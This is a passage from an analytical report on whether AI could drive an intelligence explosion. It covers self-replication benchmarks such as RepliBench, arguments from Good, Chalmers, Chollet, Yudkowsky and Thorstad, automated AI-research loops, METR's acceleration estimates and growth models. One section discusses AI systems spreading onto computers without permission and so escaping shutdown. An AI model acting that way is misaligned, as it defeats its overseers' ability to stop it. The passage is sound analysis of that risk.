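In April 2025 the UK AI Security Institute published RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks in 20 groups covering four abilities: obtaining money and computing power, obtaining a model's parameters, getting a copy to run on another computer, and keeping it running for a long time. The researchers tested five models. The best, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50 per cent on 15 of the 20 groups, and on 9 when they counted only the hardest versions. It did well at renting computers, but the models struggled with identity checks and with keeping copies running reliably. The institute concluded that none of the five posed a credible threat of self-replication.

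These scores overstate how reliable the models are, because a model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts. A model that succeeds on 7 per cent of attempts has a 52 per cent chance of passing. Real replication would also require success at every stage. A model with a 60 per cent chance of success at each of four independent stages would complete all four only 13 per cent of the time.

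In December 2025, however, the institute reported that the best models' success rate on its replication tests had risen from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent. It still thought these models were unlikely to replicate themselves outside the laboratory. Models have improved a great deal since, so the 2025 results probably understate what current ones can do.

In March 2025, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that 11 of the 32 AI systems they tested could create a working copy of themselves without human help. In an earlier experiment, one model had succeeded in 50 per cent of trials and another in 90 per cent. But the systems already had access to their own files and to a computer that could run them. Copying a file under those conditions is a fairly ordinary programming task. RepliBench is better evidence because it also covers the harder stages of replication.

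### Whether the argument needs self-replication

The argument requires only that someone can copy the machines and has the chips to run the copies, so the machines need not copy themselves. Companies already run enormous numbers of copies of their models because customers pay for them, and a company with an AI system as good as its best researchers would have an obvious reason to run as many copies as it could. The fourth premise should therefore begin "people or machines could copy such systems", which is already true of today's models.

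Self-replication matters more to whether people could stop an intelligence explosion. A ban or a shutdown works only if people control the computers, and a system that could spread without permission might escape that control. It would have trouble spreading unnoticed. A model like Kimi K2.6 is far too large for an ordinary laptop, and a leading model running on stolen computing power would use enough of it to attract attention. Smaller models are easier to hide but less capable.

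The number of copies could grow severalfold each year without a closed industrial system, for as long as the chip industry kept up its recent pace. Such a system would matter later, once human-run factories could no longer expand fast enough. But more copies speed up AI research only if they can do that research well, and making a million copies of a system that cannot design a better one will not enable them to do so.

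## Fourth premise, second half: machines that improve themselves

A hundred thousand copies of an AI system amount to a research staff only if the system can do research. The second half of the fourth premise is that the system can do research and would use it to produce a better system, which would then produce a better one. AI companies already use their models to help build the next ones. The open questions are whether this could continue without people and whether the gains would be sustained from one round to the next.

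### Good's inference

I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion takes up only a few lines. Written out in full, it goes like this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is better than any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine is better than any person at designing machines.
4. People designed the first such machine.
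5. It can therefore design a better machine than people can, and so a better machine than itself.
6. The same reasoning applies to the new machine, and to every machine after it.

The fifth step depends on what "better at designing" means. One architect may be better than another because she draws the same plans in half the time, or because she draws plans that the other could not produce. A machine that was better only in speed would design the same machines sooner.

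Good also compared the machine with individual people, but teams design modern AI systems. A machine that outperformed each engineer in a company could still design a worse system than the whole company. Copying the machine closes much of this gap, since thousands of copies can divide the work as a company does.

Even if we grant all this, Good's reasoning shows only that each machine in a series would be better than the last, not how much better.

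### The proportionality thesis

Chalmers fills this gap with what he calls a proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Let D(x) be the intelligence of the best system that a designer with intelligence x can make. If designer a is more intelligent than designer b, then

D(a)/D(b) ≥ a/b.

Suppose people have an intelligence of 1 and can build a machine with an intelligence of 1.1. The machine is 1.1 times as intelligent as its makers, so it can build a machine at least 1.1 times as intelligent as the best they can build, giving an intelligence of at least 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21. After n generations, intelligence has reached at least 1.1ⁿ.

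The table compares this with two series in which the gains shrink. In the middle column, the gain is 10 per cent divided by the generation number. In the last column, it halves with each generation.

| Generation | Gains of 10%, 10%, 10%, 10%… | Gains of 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5%… | Gains of 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25%… |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 1.19 | 1.18 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 1.33 | 1.21 |
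| 50 | 117 | 1.56 | 1.21 |

Every machine in the table designs a better one, so all three series fit Good's conclusion, but only the series with constant gains produces anything like an explosion. The series in the middle column has no upper limit, but a hundredfold increase would take about 6 × 10¹⁹ generations.

Chalmers thinks gains might grow, because designers who were 10 per cent more capable would probably make all sorts of breakthroughs. That is a guess, but he needs the thesis to hold only for one type of system, and only for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence. The process could also start far below the human level, with a system that was good at improving AI and poor at most other things.

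A series of small improvements can get stuck at a design that every small change makes worse. For example, tinkering with a propeller won't turn it into a jet engine. Chalmers replies that intelligent systems can vary in very many ways, so there will usually be some way to keep improving them, and that designers can also jump to a very different design, as the inventors of the jet engine did.

### Chollet and Yudkowsky on environment and culture

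In 2017 François Chollet, who created the neural-network library Keras, published an essay against the idea of an intelligence explosion. He argued that general intelligence does not exist, because every intelligent system is specialised for its own situation. A human brain in the body of an octopus might not survive more than a few days, and children who grow up without human company do not develop human intelligence. If intelligence depends this much on a body and a culture, redesigning the brain or the program alone will not raise it much.

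Eliezer Yudkowsky answered him in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*. Chollet had cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no method of solving problems beats random chance across all possible problems. Yudkowsky points out that the real world is full of patterns, and that some methods can handle many more of these patterns than others. He compares several ways of predicting coin tosses:

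- A program that always gives heads a probability of 0.73 does well only with coins that have exactly that bias.
- Laplace's rule gives heads a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2) after h heads in n tosses, so it can learn the bias of any coin. After 150 heads in 225 tosses, the probability is 151/227, or about two-thirds.
- A person can also notice that heads, tails, tails keeps repeating, and predict every later toss. Laplace's rule would go on giving heads a probability of about one-third.

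Each method on the list is more general than the one above it, because it works on more kinds of coin. Human intelligence is more general than an octopus's in the same sense, which is why people have been able to walk on the Moon.

Yudkowsky also thinks the children who grew up alone prove less than they seem to. Human children have nearly always lived among people, so the human brain never had to evolve the ability to develop without them. Their case therefore doesn't show how much of human ability comes from culture, or whether engineers could supply it another way. The original AlphaGo learned from a database of human games, but AlphaGo Zero used none and was far better than any human within three days.

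Few skills are as easy to practise alone as Go, but language models have since learned from an enormous amount of human writing, so dependence on culture no longer looks like much of a barrier. A weaker version of Chollet's point still holds, because an AI system cannot find out how the world works just by rewriting its own code and will have to do experiments.

### Chiang's compiler

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang gives a different reason for doubt in *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter* (2021). A compiler is a program that translates other programs from a language people can read into instructions a computer can run. Since a compiler is itself a program, it can also translate itself:

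1. A programmer has an old compiler that runs slowly and produces slow programs.
2. She writes a better one, which produces fast programs, and translates it with the old one. The new compiler still runs slowly, because the old one translated it.
3. She uses the new compiler to translate its own source code. The result runs fast and produces fast programs.
4. She does this again and gets exactly the same compiler.

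The compiler has improved itself once and will never do so again. For any further improvement, someone has to write a better compiler.

Chiang's example shows that a program able to improve itself may not be able to keep doing so. But a compiler stops improving because its job is to translate source code without changing what the code does, so it cannot come up with a new way of compiling. An AI system that does research can rewrite the source code, a task Chiang leaves to the programmer.

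Some AI systems behave much like the compiler. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) discusses methods in which a language model criticises and revises its own answers. The answers stop improving after a few rounds, and without outside feedback the revisions often make them worse. Training each model on the output of earlier models can also lead to model collapse, in which the output loses its variety. A model that misjudged an answer the first time may well misjudge it again, so self-improvement works better with an outside check, such as a test that a program has to pass.

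### Hanson and Yudkowsky on where improvement happens

Chiang does believe in recursive improvement for civilisation as a whole, which keeps inventing tools that help people invent more tools. The economist Robin Hanson had defended a similar view in 2008, in a long debate with Yudkowsky on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky argued that a single AI project might improve itself so fast that it overtook the rest of the world. Hanson expected improvement to come from the whole economy, as it usually has, with many firms that make different things, trade with each other and copy each other. A firm that made all its own tools would fall behind competitors who could buy the best ones from anyone.

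Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, an engineer who proposed in 1962 using computers to make people better at intellectual work, including improving computers. His team built the first computer mouse and an early hypertext system but did not overtake the rest of the industry. Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools were not recursive enough. A mouse makes a programmer only slightly better at inventing the next tool, so each gain leads to a much smaller one, as in the last column of the table above.

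Events since then give both of them some support. AI developers depend on chip factories, power companies and the writing of millions of people, and several developers have stayed close to one another, much as Hanson expected. But he also expected progress to come from many specialised tools, and general-purpose models have replaced a lot of those. Leading companies also use their best models internally before selling them, so some of the benefit stays within the company.

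A Singularity could still happen if Hanson is right, because an economy that improved itself at explosive speed would also break with earlier history. The main difference is that one machine or company would be less likely to end up in control.

### Improvement loops in use

AI systems already help with several parts of AI development. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, Claude writes 80 per cent of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5 per cent before the company released a preview of its programming tool Claude Code. *When Intelligence Learns to Invent Itself* reports that Anthropic's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. People still choose the projects and decide what to release.

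Eight times as much code does not mean eight times as much progress. Thomas Kwa of METR points out that if the rest of the work is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can raise even code output only so far. If engineers spend half their time on other work that they cannot speed up, even instant coding would only double their output. Unless coding used to take at least seven-eighths of the engineers' time, an eightfold increase suggests that AI has sped up much of the other work too, or that much of the extra code is less useful.

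AI agents can also improve training methods by changing a training program, running it and keeping the change if the result is better. *Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an agent that did this with nanochat, a small program for training language models. It ran about 700 experiments and found about 20 improvements that also worked outside the original test. They cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, by 11 per cent, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. People chose the program and the measure of success, but within those limits the agent could make and test changes by itself.

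Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve works in a similar way. Gemini models propose changes to a program, an automatic evaluator scores them, and the system builds on the best ones. AlphaEvolve sped up a kernel, a small and heavily used piece of code, by 23 per cent. Google uses this kernel to train Gemini, so Gemini helped to speed up the training of later Gemini models. But total training time fell by only 1 per cent, according to *Open with a number*. The kernel must therefore have accounted for about 5 per cent of that time, which is the most that any speedup of it could have saved.

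Google has also used AlphaEvolve to improve the design of its AI chips. This loop is much slower, because engineers have to verify each change and a factory has to make the chip before anyone can train a model on it.

The last of these loops concerns scaffolding, the software that gives a model its instructions, tools and memory. The Darwin Gödel Machine, built by the Japanese company Sakana AI, rewrites its own scaffolding, tests the new version and keeps changes that help. Its score on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, rose from 20 to 50 per cent. The language model inside it stayed the same, and people chose the test.

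Zhang and colleagues classify nearly all such systems as weak self-improvers, which get better at a task without getting better at making improvements. They conclude that no deployed system has convincingly achieved strong self-improvement, in which the ability to make improvements also grows. The Darwin Gödel Machine is a borderline case because it rewrites its own program, so becoming better at programming should also make it better at improving itself.

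### Has AI sped up AI research?

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which accompanied a new model, Argon. The report found that AI was automating some parts of the work but that people remained involved. A passage from the report, quoted by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *布林谈Gemini 4* (2026), describes AI agents that write most of the company's production code and fix bugs, though people must still review changes before submission.

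At the end of November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that AI helps the laboratory design architectures, tune settings, generate training data and debug new models. Kavukcuoglu said that people would continue to oversee the process, and did not claim that it runs by itself.

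Both statements can be true. AI may help at many stages without measurably changing the overall pace, and later models may have benefited more than Argon did. Google also had reason to be modest in its October safety report, where a large acceleration would have raised concerns, and to sound more impressive in November, when it had new models to sell. It had released four Gemini 4 models in five weeks, but they offered different trade-offs between speed and depth, so the release dates are weak evidence of faster research.

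The most thorough outside study so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main results. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of a broad capabilities index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

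The estimate is less certain than that interval suggests. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that other ways of analysing the scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check it. But METR's staff saw it and are confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration.

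The result surprised some specialists. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. In a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed low catastrophic risks, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed its early warning threshold.

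If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. With simple numbers, the reasoning is as follows:

1. Progress comes from more computing power and from better methods. Suppose each used to contribute half. If only the methods improve faster, they must improve three times as fast to double the total, because ½ + ½ × 3 = 2.
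2. Finding better methods requires both researchers and experiments. If labour and computing power for experiments are equally important, output rises with the square root of labour. Tripling it then takes 3² = 9 times as much labour.
3. Faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more labour still.

Cotra suggests a figure of about 10, with a lot of uncertainty. Anthropic's employees informally put the speed-up from internal models at about 12. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because people are bad at estimating how much AI helps them. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for this reason, as well as for its small sample and the framing of its questions.

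### Partial and full automation

The *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* describes Google's separate safety thresholds for AI that accelerates AI research and AI that automates it. An intelligence explosion probably requires nearly full automation. If AI did 90 per cent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, research would go ten times as fast. Better AI would then make no difference until it could do some of the remaining 10 per cent.

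So far, the evidence points to partial automation. Google's engineers still review the code that AI writes. Cotra estimates a tenfold speed-up of researchers at Anthropic, but AI that does only 90 per cent of their work could produce that speed-up, so the estimate doesn't show that AI could continue the research without them.

METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot judge how strong this finding is. He also quotes Benjamin Todd, who projected from Anthropic's internal data that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. The projection holds only if the last tasks are about as easy to automate as the earlier ones, but they may well be the hardest.

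According to 凤凰网, researchers from companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind said in an October report by Gladstone AI that recursive self-improvement would begin even sooner, within 3 to 12 months. Kavukcuoglu uses the term for something already happening, so these researchers probably mean a loop that needs much less human help.

Judging results may be one of the last parts of research that people hand over to machines. The nanochat agent and AlphaEvolve both improve a score that people chose, and Zhang and colleagues observe that even the most sophisticated self-improving systems depend on outside benchmarks and human criteria. The only way to test a new idea in AI research may be an expensive training run, and people can still disagree about what the result means.

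### Sceptical claims from 2025

*Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) stated in late November 2025 that there had been "exactly zero instances" of the process Good described. Strictly speaking, this is still true. Anthropic says that no AI system can yet design and develop its successor on its own, and people still set the goals and choose most of the tests.

But El Louadi also claimed that improvements in performance depended entirely on resources that people control, such as computing power. METR's assessment contradicts this for 2026, even if the true speed-up is much smaller than 1.9. He also claimed that no leading model had ever proposed, tested or introduced a new kind of architecture. Faisal says AI now helps to design architectures at Google, which is not the same as inventing a new kind. But inventing a new kind of architecture is a high standard, and AlphaEvolve had already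 sped up Gemini's training when El Louadi wrote. He cites reports on AlphaEvolve, yet lists recursive self-improvement as "unobserved".

El Louadi also argues that AI research is bringing diminishing returns. He compares annual gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, with spending on research and development. The gains fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, while annual spending rose from about $50 billion to a projected $250 billion. But no model can score above 100 per cent on MMLU, so the gains had to shrink as scores approached that limit, regardless of how fast AI was improving. He adds that if AI were automating its own development, each improvement should need less human effort and computing power. That may be true, but total spending could still rise, because companies have more reason to pay for research when each dollar buys more progress.

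## How fast self-improvement could go

AI research done entirely by machines might keep getting faster, or it might slow down because each improvement makes the next one harder to find. Researchers usually study these possibilities with one short equation, and much of the disagreement over an intelligence explosion is about the size of a single number in it.

### The growth equation

The equation is

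dA/dt = kA^r.

A measures how good AI systems are, dA/dt is the speed at which A rises, and k sets the overall pace. The exponent r determines how strongly better AI speeds up further progress:

- If r is 0, A rises by the same amount every year, however high it already is.
- If r is between 0 and 1, the yearly gains get larger, but the percentage growth rate falls.
- If r is exactly 1, doubling A doubles the speed of progress. The percentage growth rate stays constant, so growth is exponential.
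- If r is above 1, the percentage growth rate rises along with A, and A passes every finite level before a fixed date. This is singular growth.

The difference is easiest to see in doublings, because each doubling of A takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes a year, the later ones go as follows:

| r | Second doubling | Ten doublings (about a thousandfold) | Twenty doublings (about a millionfold) |
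|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.15 years | 20 years | 101 years |
| 1 | 1 year | 10 years | 20 years |
| 1.2 | 0.87 years | 5.8 years | 7.2 years |

If r were 1.2, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 7.7 years. Hardly anyone expects this to happen literally, but Toby Ord points out that the equation could still describe growth better than an exponential would over several factors of ten, until AI came near some limit.

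### Where r comes from

Recent models use A for the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much work it does with a given amount of computing power. They start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for the growth of technology:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β).

L is the amount of research labour, and δ is how productive each researcher is. The other two numbers represent two ways research can produce less than expected.

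λ allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.7, they make progress only 2^0.7 ≈ 1.62 times as fast, because some of them repeat each other's work or get in each other's way.

β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5 and the number of researchers stays the same, each doubling of A cuts the percentage growth rate to 2^(−0.5), or 71 per cent of what it was.

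When people do all the research, growth slows down unless the number of researchers keeps rising. Automation changes this because better software also means more researchers. Substituting the earlier formula for AI labour, L = C × A, where C is computing power, gives

dA/dt = δ(CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β).

If C is fixed, δC^λ is a constant that does the job of k, and the exponent is

r = 1 + λ − β.

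Growth therefore speeds up if λ is greater than β. Suppose λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, so that r is 1.2. When A doubles, the AI workforce also doubles, which multiplies the growth rate by 1.62. But new ideas become harder to find, which multiplies it by 0.71. Together, these effects multiply the growth rate by 1.15, so the next doubling takes less time. If β is 0.9 instead, r is 0.8. The harder ideas then multiply the growth rate by 0.54, the combined multiplier is 0.87, and each doubling takes longer than the last.

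Some papers use r for the ratio λ/β, which is above 1 in exactly the same cases. This ratio is 1.4 in the first example and 0.78 in the second. To avoid confusion, this report calls λ/β the returns ratio from here on.

The model describes a labour explosion, not rising intelligence. Ord regards the result as something like a lower bound, because the researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent whenever that was more useful.

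### Faster than exponential, but not singular

With a power of A on the right-hand side, all growth faster than exponential is singular. Ord shows that this is a consequence of choosing a power. His main counterexample is

dA/dt = A log A.

Here the percentage growth rate is log A, which rises without limit, so A eventually overtakes every exponential curve. But log A grows only exponentially, so A is finite on every date. If log A doubles every year, for example, A squares itself every year, going from 10 to 100, then to 10,000, then to 100 million.

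To test whether growth is singular, one can add up the time A spends on each small part of its climb. If A rises at speed f(A), a small step dA takes a time of dA/f(A), and growth is singular if the total

∫ dA/f(A), from the starting level to infinity,

is finite. It is finite for A^1.2 and infinite for A log A.

Growth of this kind could occur if each AI researcher's productivity rose with the logarithm of the number of colleagues, perhaps because they learned from one another. Kurzweil preferred the equation because he found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. Ord admits that only a narrow range of equations gives growth between exponential and singular, and that a little duplicated effort would push growth out of that range. The range is much wider when the model includes the time each improvement takes.

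### Generation time

A new AI system has to be trained before it can start work, a delay that a differential equation leaves out because it treats improvement as continuous. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) note in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that a training run can take three months or more. Ord calls the time needed for one cycle of improvement the generation time.

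If the generation time never falls below some minimum, growth cannot be singular, however large the gains are. Suppose A starts at 2 and each round adds A² to it. A then grows to 6, 42 and 1,806, and has hundreds of digits after a few more rounds. The continuous version of this rule, dA/dt = A², would reach infinity at a finite time, but the stepwise version never does, because only finitely many rounds fit before any date and each adds a finite amount.

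Ord's theorem gives the exact requirements. In a stepwise loop, growth is singular if and only if two conditions hold:

1. The generation times add up to a finite total, so that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite period.
2. A grows beyond every finite level as the rounds continue.

Generation times can shrink towards zero and still fail the first condition. If the rounds take 1 year, ½ year, ⅓ year, ¼ year and so on, their total eventually exceeds any number of years. The second condition is easy to meet, because gains of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on are enough, although they add up to only about 14 after a million rounds. Singular growth therefore depends much more on shortening the rounds than on making each more productive.

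Ray Solomonoff's 1985 model of computers designing faster computers shows what shrinking generation times can do. Suppose AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run on the new computers and think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, and the one after that six months. The total is

2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 4 years,

after which computers would be infinitely fast. This assumes that ideas do not get harder to find and that nobody has to wait for a factory.

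Now suppose that no round can take less than three months, perhaps because building and testing new hardware takes at least that long. The first four rounds are the same as before, but all later ones take three months:

| Years from the start | Speed without a minimum | Speed with a three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 8 | 8 |
| 3.75 | 16 | 16 |
| 4 | infinite | 32 |
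| 5 | – | 512 |
| 6 | – | 8,192 |

Once the rounds stop getting shorter, speed grows exponentially, rising sixteenfold every year. This is still far faster than any sustained growth in the history of computing. If each round added a fixed amount of speed instead of doubling it, growth would be linear from then on.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can be brought close to zero. Some loops are already short, such as an AI agent rewriting its own scaffolding, but they improve only a small part of the system and would soon run out of useful changes. He suggests that an explosion might go through four phases:

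1. People do the research, and A grows exponentially at a human pace.
2. AI takes over more of the work and generation times fall. The growth rate rises, so growth is faster than exponential.
3. Generation times reach their minimum. Growth is exponential again, at a much faster pace.
4. A approaches a ceiling and levels off.

An observer in the second phase might see A grow by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the one after. That would be alarming, but it would not show that growth was singular, because A would still be finite on every date if the rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month.

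### Thorstad's objections

Ord asks what explosive growth would require, while Thorstad doubts that anyone has good reason to expect it. Thorstad is willing to grant that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level. But he considers it an extraordinary claim that machine intelligence will keep growing exponentially or faster until it is orders of magnitude greater than human intelligence. He thinks this claim needs extraordinary evidence, and that showing such growth is physically possible is not enough.

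His main evidence concerns research productivity, the amount of progress that a given amount of research produces. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without putting anything back. The easy fish go first, and each later catch takes longer. His figures come from three fields:

- In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 drugs approved in the United States. By the 2000s it led to less than one.
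- Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by over 60 per cent, yet growth in crop yields per acre fell by 15 per cent.
- Between 1971 and 2014, research productivity in the chip industry fell by a factor of 18. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, as Moore's law describes, only because companies put in vastly more labour and money.

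Replacing human researchers with machines would not restore the supply of easy discoveries. Thorstad accepts that machines would keep track of a large body of knowledge better than humans, but he points out that discoveries get harder because of the problem itself, whoever is working on it.

He also expects bottlenecks. If machines automate 90 per cent of research but cannot speed up the remaining tenth, research can become at most ten times as fast. In general, if machines cannot speed up a fraction s of the work, the whole can become at most 1/s times as fast.

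Hardware faces physical limits too. Thorstad notes that the transistors in the best chips are only about ten atoms wide, and that packing them more densely makes chips overheat. His last objection relies on Thompson and colleagues' finding that exponential growth in computing power brings only linear improvement. If intelligence had risen in proportion to the number of transistors on a chip, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent between 1972 and 2022, which few people would accept.

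Thorstad uses the same data against Nick Bostrom, who argues that the speed of improvement equals the design effort applied divided by how hard the system is to improve. In one of Bostrom's models, effort is proportional to the system's intelligence, I, and difficulty is 1/I. The speed of improvement is then proportional to I², and intelligence becomes infinite in a finite time. To justify the assumption that difficulty falls, Bostrom supposes that capacity doubles every 18 months with roughly constant effort, in line with Moore's law and software advances. Thorstad replies that the effort behind Moore's law was nowhere near constant and that transistor counts do not measure intelligence. Both points are correct, and they leave this version of Bostrom's argument with little support.

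### Falling productivity does not settle the question

The growth equation already accounts for falling research productivity through β. The question is whether extra AI labour would outweigh that fall, and Moore's law gives more reason to think so than Thorstad suggests. Over 43 years, research effort rose eighteenfold, or about 4.2 doublings, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times. That is about five doublings of transistors for each doubling of effort, a returns ratio of about 5. If every doubling of transistors had also doubled the number of researchers, progress would have sped up dramatically despite the eighteenfold fall in productivity.

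Drugs and crops differ from AI because they can't do research. Even when a field's research productivity is falling steeply, its progress can speed up if its products do the research, or slow down if they don't.

The chip industry's returns ratio is not a good estimate for AI software. It uses spending as the measure of research effort, but that spending bought equipment as well as labour, and nobody knows whether software improves in the same way as chips. Chan and colleagues prefer estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who studied progress in three areas of AI research. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of the returns ratio range from 1.2 to 1.9, but for two of the three areas the 90 per cent interval includes values well below 1.

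Chan and colleagues work out how quickly progress would accelerate on the central estimates:

1. The averages for the three areas are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so λ − β is 0.39.
2. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39 ≈ 1.31, so the next doubling takes about 76 per cent as long.
3. The growth rate is ten times as high after about 8.5 doublings.
4. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate for the efficiency of training, all of this takes about 17 months. By then, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

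The calculation assumes full automation and no shortage of data or of computing power for experiments. It also uses a λ of 1.40, which is odd. At that value, doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas duplicated effort would make it less than twice as fast. A returns ratio above 1 means that progress would speed up, but it doesn't determine how quickly. If λ and β were both half as large, the ratio would be the same, but the tenfold acceleration would take about 32 months.

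The estimates could also be too high or too low. They come from years when computing power grew very quickly, and some of the gains credited to better software may have depended on that growth. If so, the true ratio is lower. But most of the estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, such as better use of tools, and counting them would raise the ratio.

### More workers and more kinds of work

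The simple model treats many mediocre researchers as equivalent to one brilliant researcher, who may be able to do work that they can't. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, separates two kinds of progress. Efficiency is how much work AI does with a given amount of computing power on tasks it can already perform. Capability is the share of research tasks it can perform.

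If computing power and human staff are held fixed, an explosion in this model requires AI efficiency and capability to both improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks ever faster, but the tasks that people still have to do limit the overall pace. If only capability improves, a fixed amount of AI labour is spread over more and more tasks.

Each kind of progress has its own returns ratio, and both must be above 1. Tadepalli's central estimates are 1.07 for efficiency (95 per cent interval 0.45 to 2.52) and 3.45 for capability (interval 0.60 to 8.22). To combine the uncertainties, he drew 200,000 sets of values from the plausible ranges, and both ratios were above 1 in 49 per cent of them. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, since he chose the ranges to span the published evidence and much of that evidence is weak. A firmer result is that efficiency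 had the lower ratio in 80 per cent of the draws, so it is the more likely obstacle.

Other estimates of the efficiency ratio are scattered around the same threshold:

| Basis of the estimate | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Computer vision (Davidson and Houlden) | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Computer vision (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Language models (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |

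Tadepalli's work also suggests a partial answer to Thorstad's bottleneck argument. The tenfold cap holds only while machines cannot speed up a tenth of the work, and that share can shrink. Using METR's data, Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of AI's time horizon automates about 60 per cent of the research that still requires people. If a tenth of the work is left, one doubling reduces it to 4 per cent and a second to 1.6 per cent, which raises the cap from tenfold to 25-fold and then to about 62-fold.

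This helps only with tasks that a machine can take over. A training run that needs three months on the available chips takes that long whether a person or a machine starts it. Chan and colleagues suggest improving the same model repeatedly after its initial training, or finding ways to train models with less computation, but they say it is unclear how far either approach can go.

### A few fast doublings may be enough

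Thorstad concedes that falling productivity may not severely threaten research that takes us only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond what we know. He is arguing against growth over many orders of magnitude, but much less growth could still change the world.

Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1, but the starting speed matters as well. Suppose r is only 0.8, and automation makes the first doubling of AI software efficiency take one month. Progress then slows down the whole time, and the eleventh doubling takes four months, but the first ten take only about 20 months in total. After those ten doublings, the software is a thousand times more efficient, so the developer could run a thousand times as many AI researchers on the same chips.

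A starting doubling time of one month is not absurd. It is between four and five times as fast as the current doubling time that Chan and colleagues use. They estimate that OpenAI's computing power alone could run the equivalent of at least two million top researchers, if AI of that standard cost about as much to run as today's models. Frontier companies now employ thousands of researchers. But the extra labour would produce such a speed-up only if there were enough computing power for experiments.

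Even a constant speed-up could be serious. Ord points out that if AI research went ten times as fast, without accelerating further, it would deliver a decade of progress every year. Tenfold is also the maximum speed-up in Thorstad's example of a process in which one tenth of the work cannot be sped up.

*Rebooting the singularity* similarly replies to the sceptics that a weak version of the singularity hypothesis is much easier to defend than a strong one and nearly as worrying for AI safety. Thorstad's objections succeed against anyone who claims to know that growth will continue until machines are as far above people as people are above mice, but they do much less to rule out a few years of extremely rapid progress.

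### Can researchers make up for a lack of chips?

All the calculations so far leave out the computing power needed for experiments. A million AI researchers could have excellent ideas for training better models but no spare chips to test them on. How much this matters depends on whether researchers can substitute labour for computing power, for instance by designing experiments more carefully or learning more from small ones.

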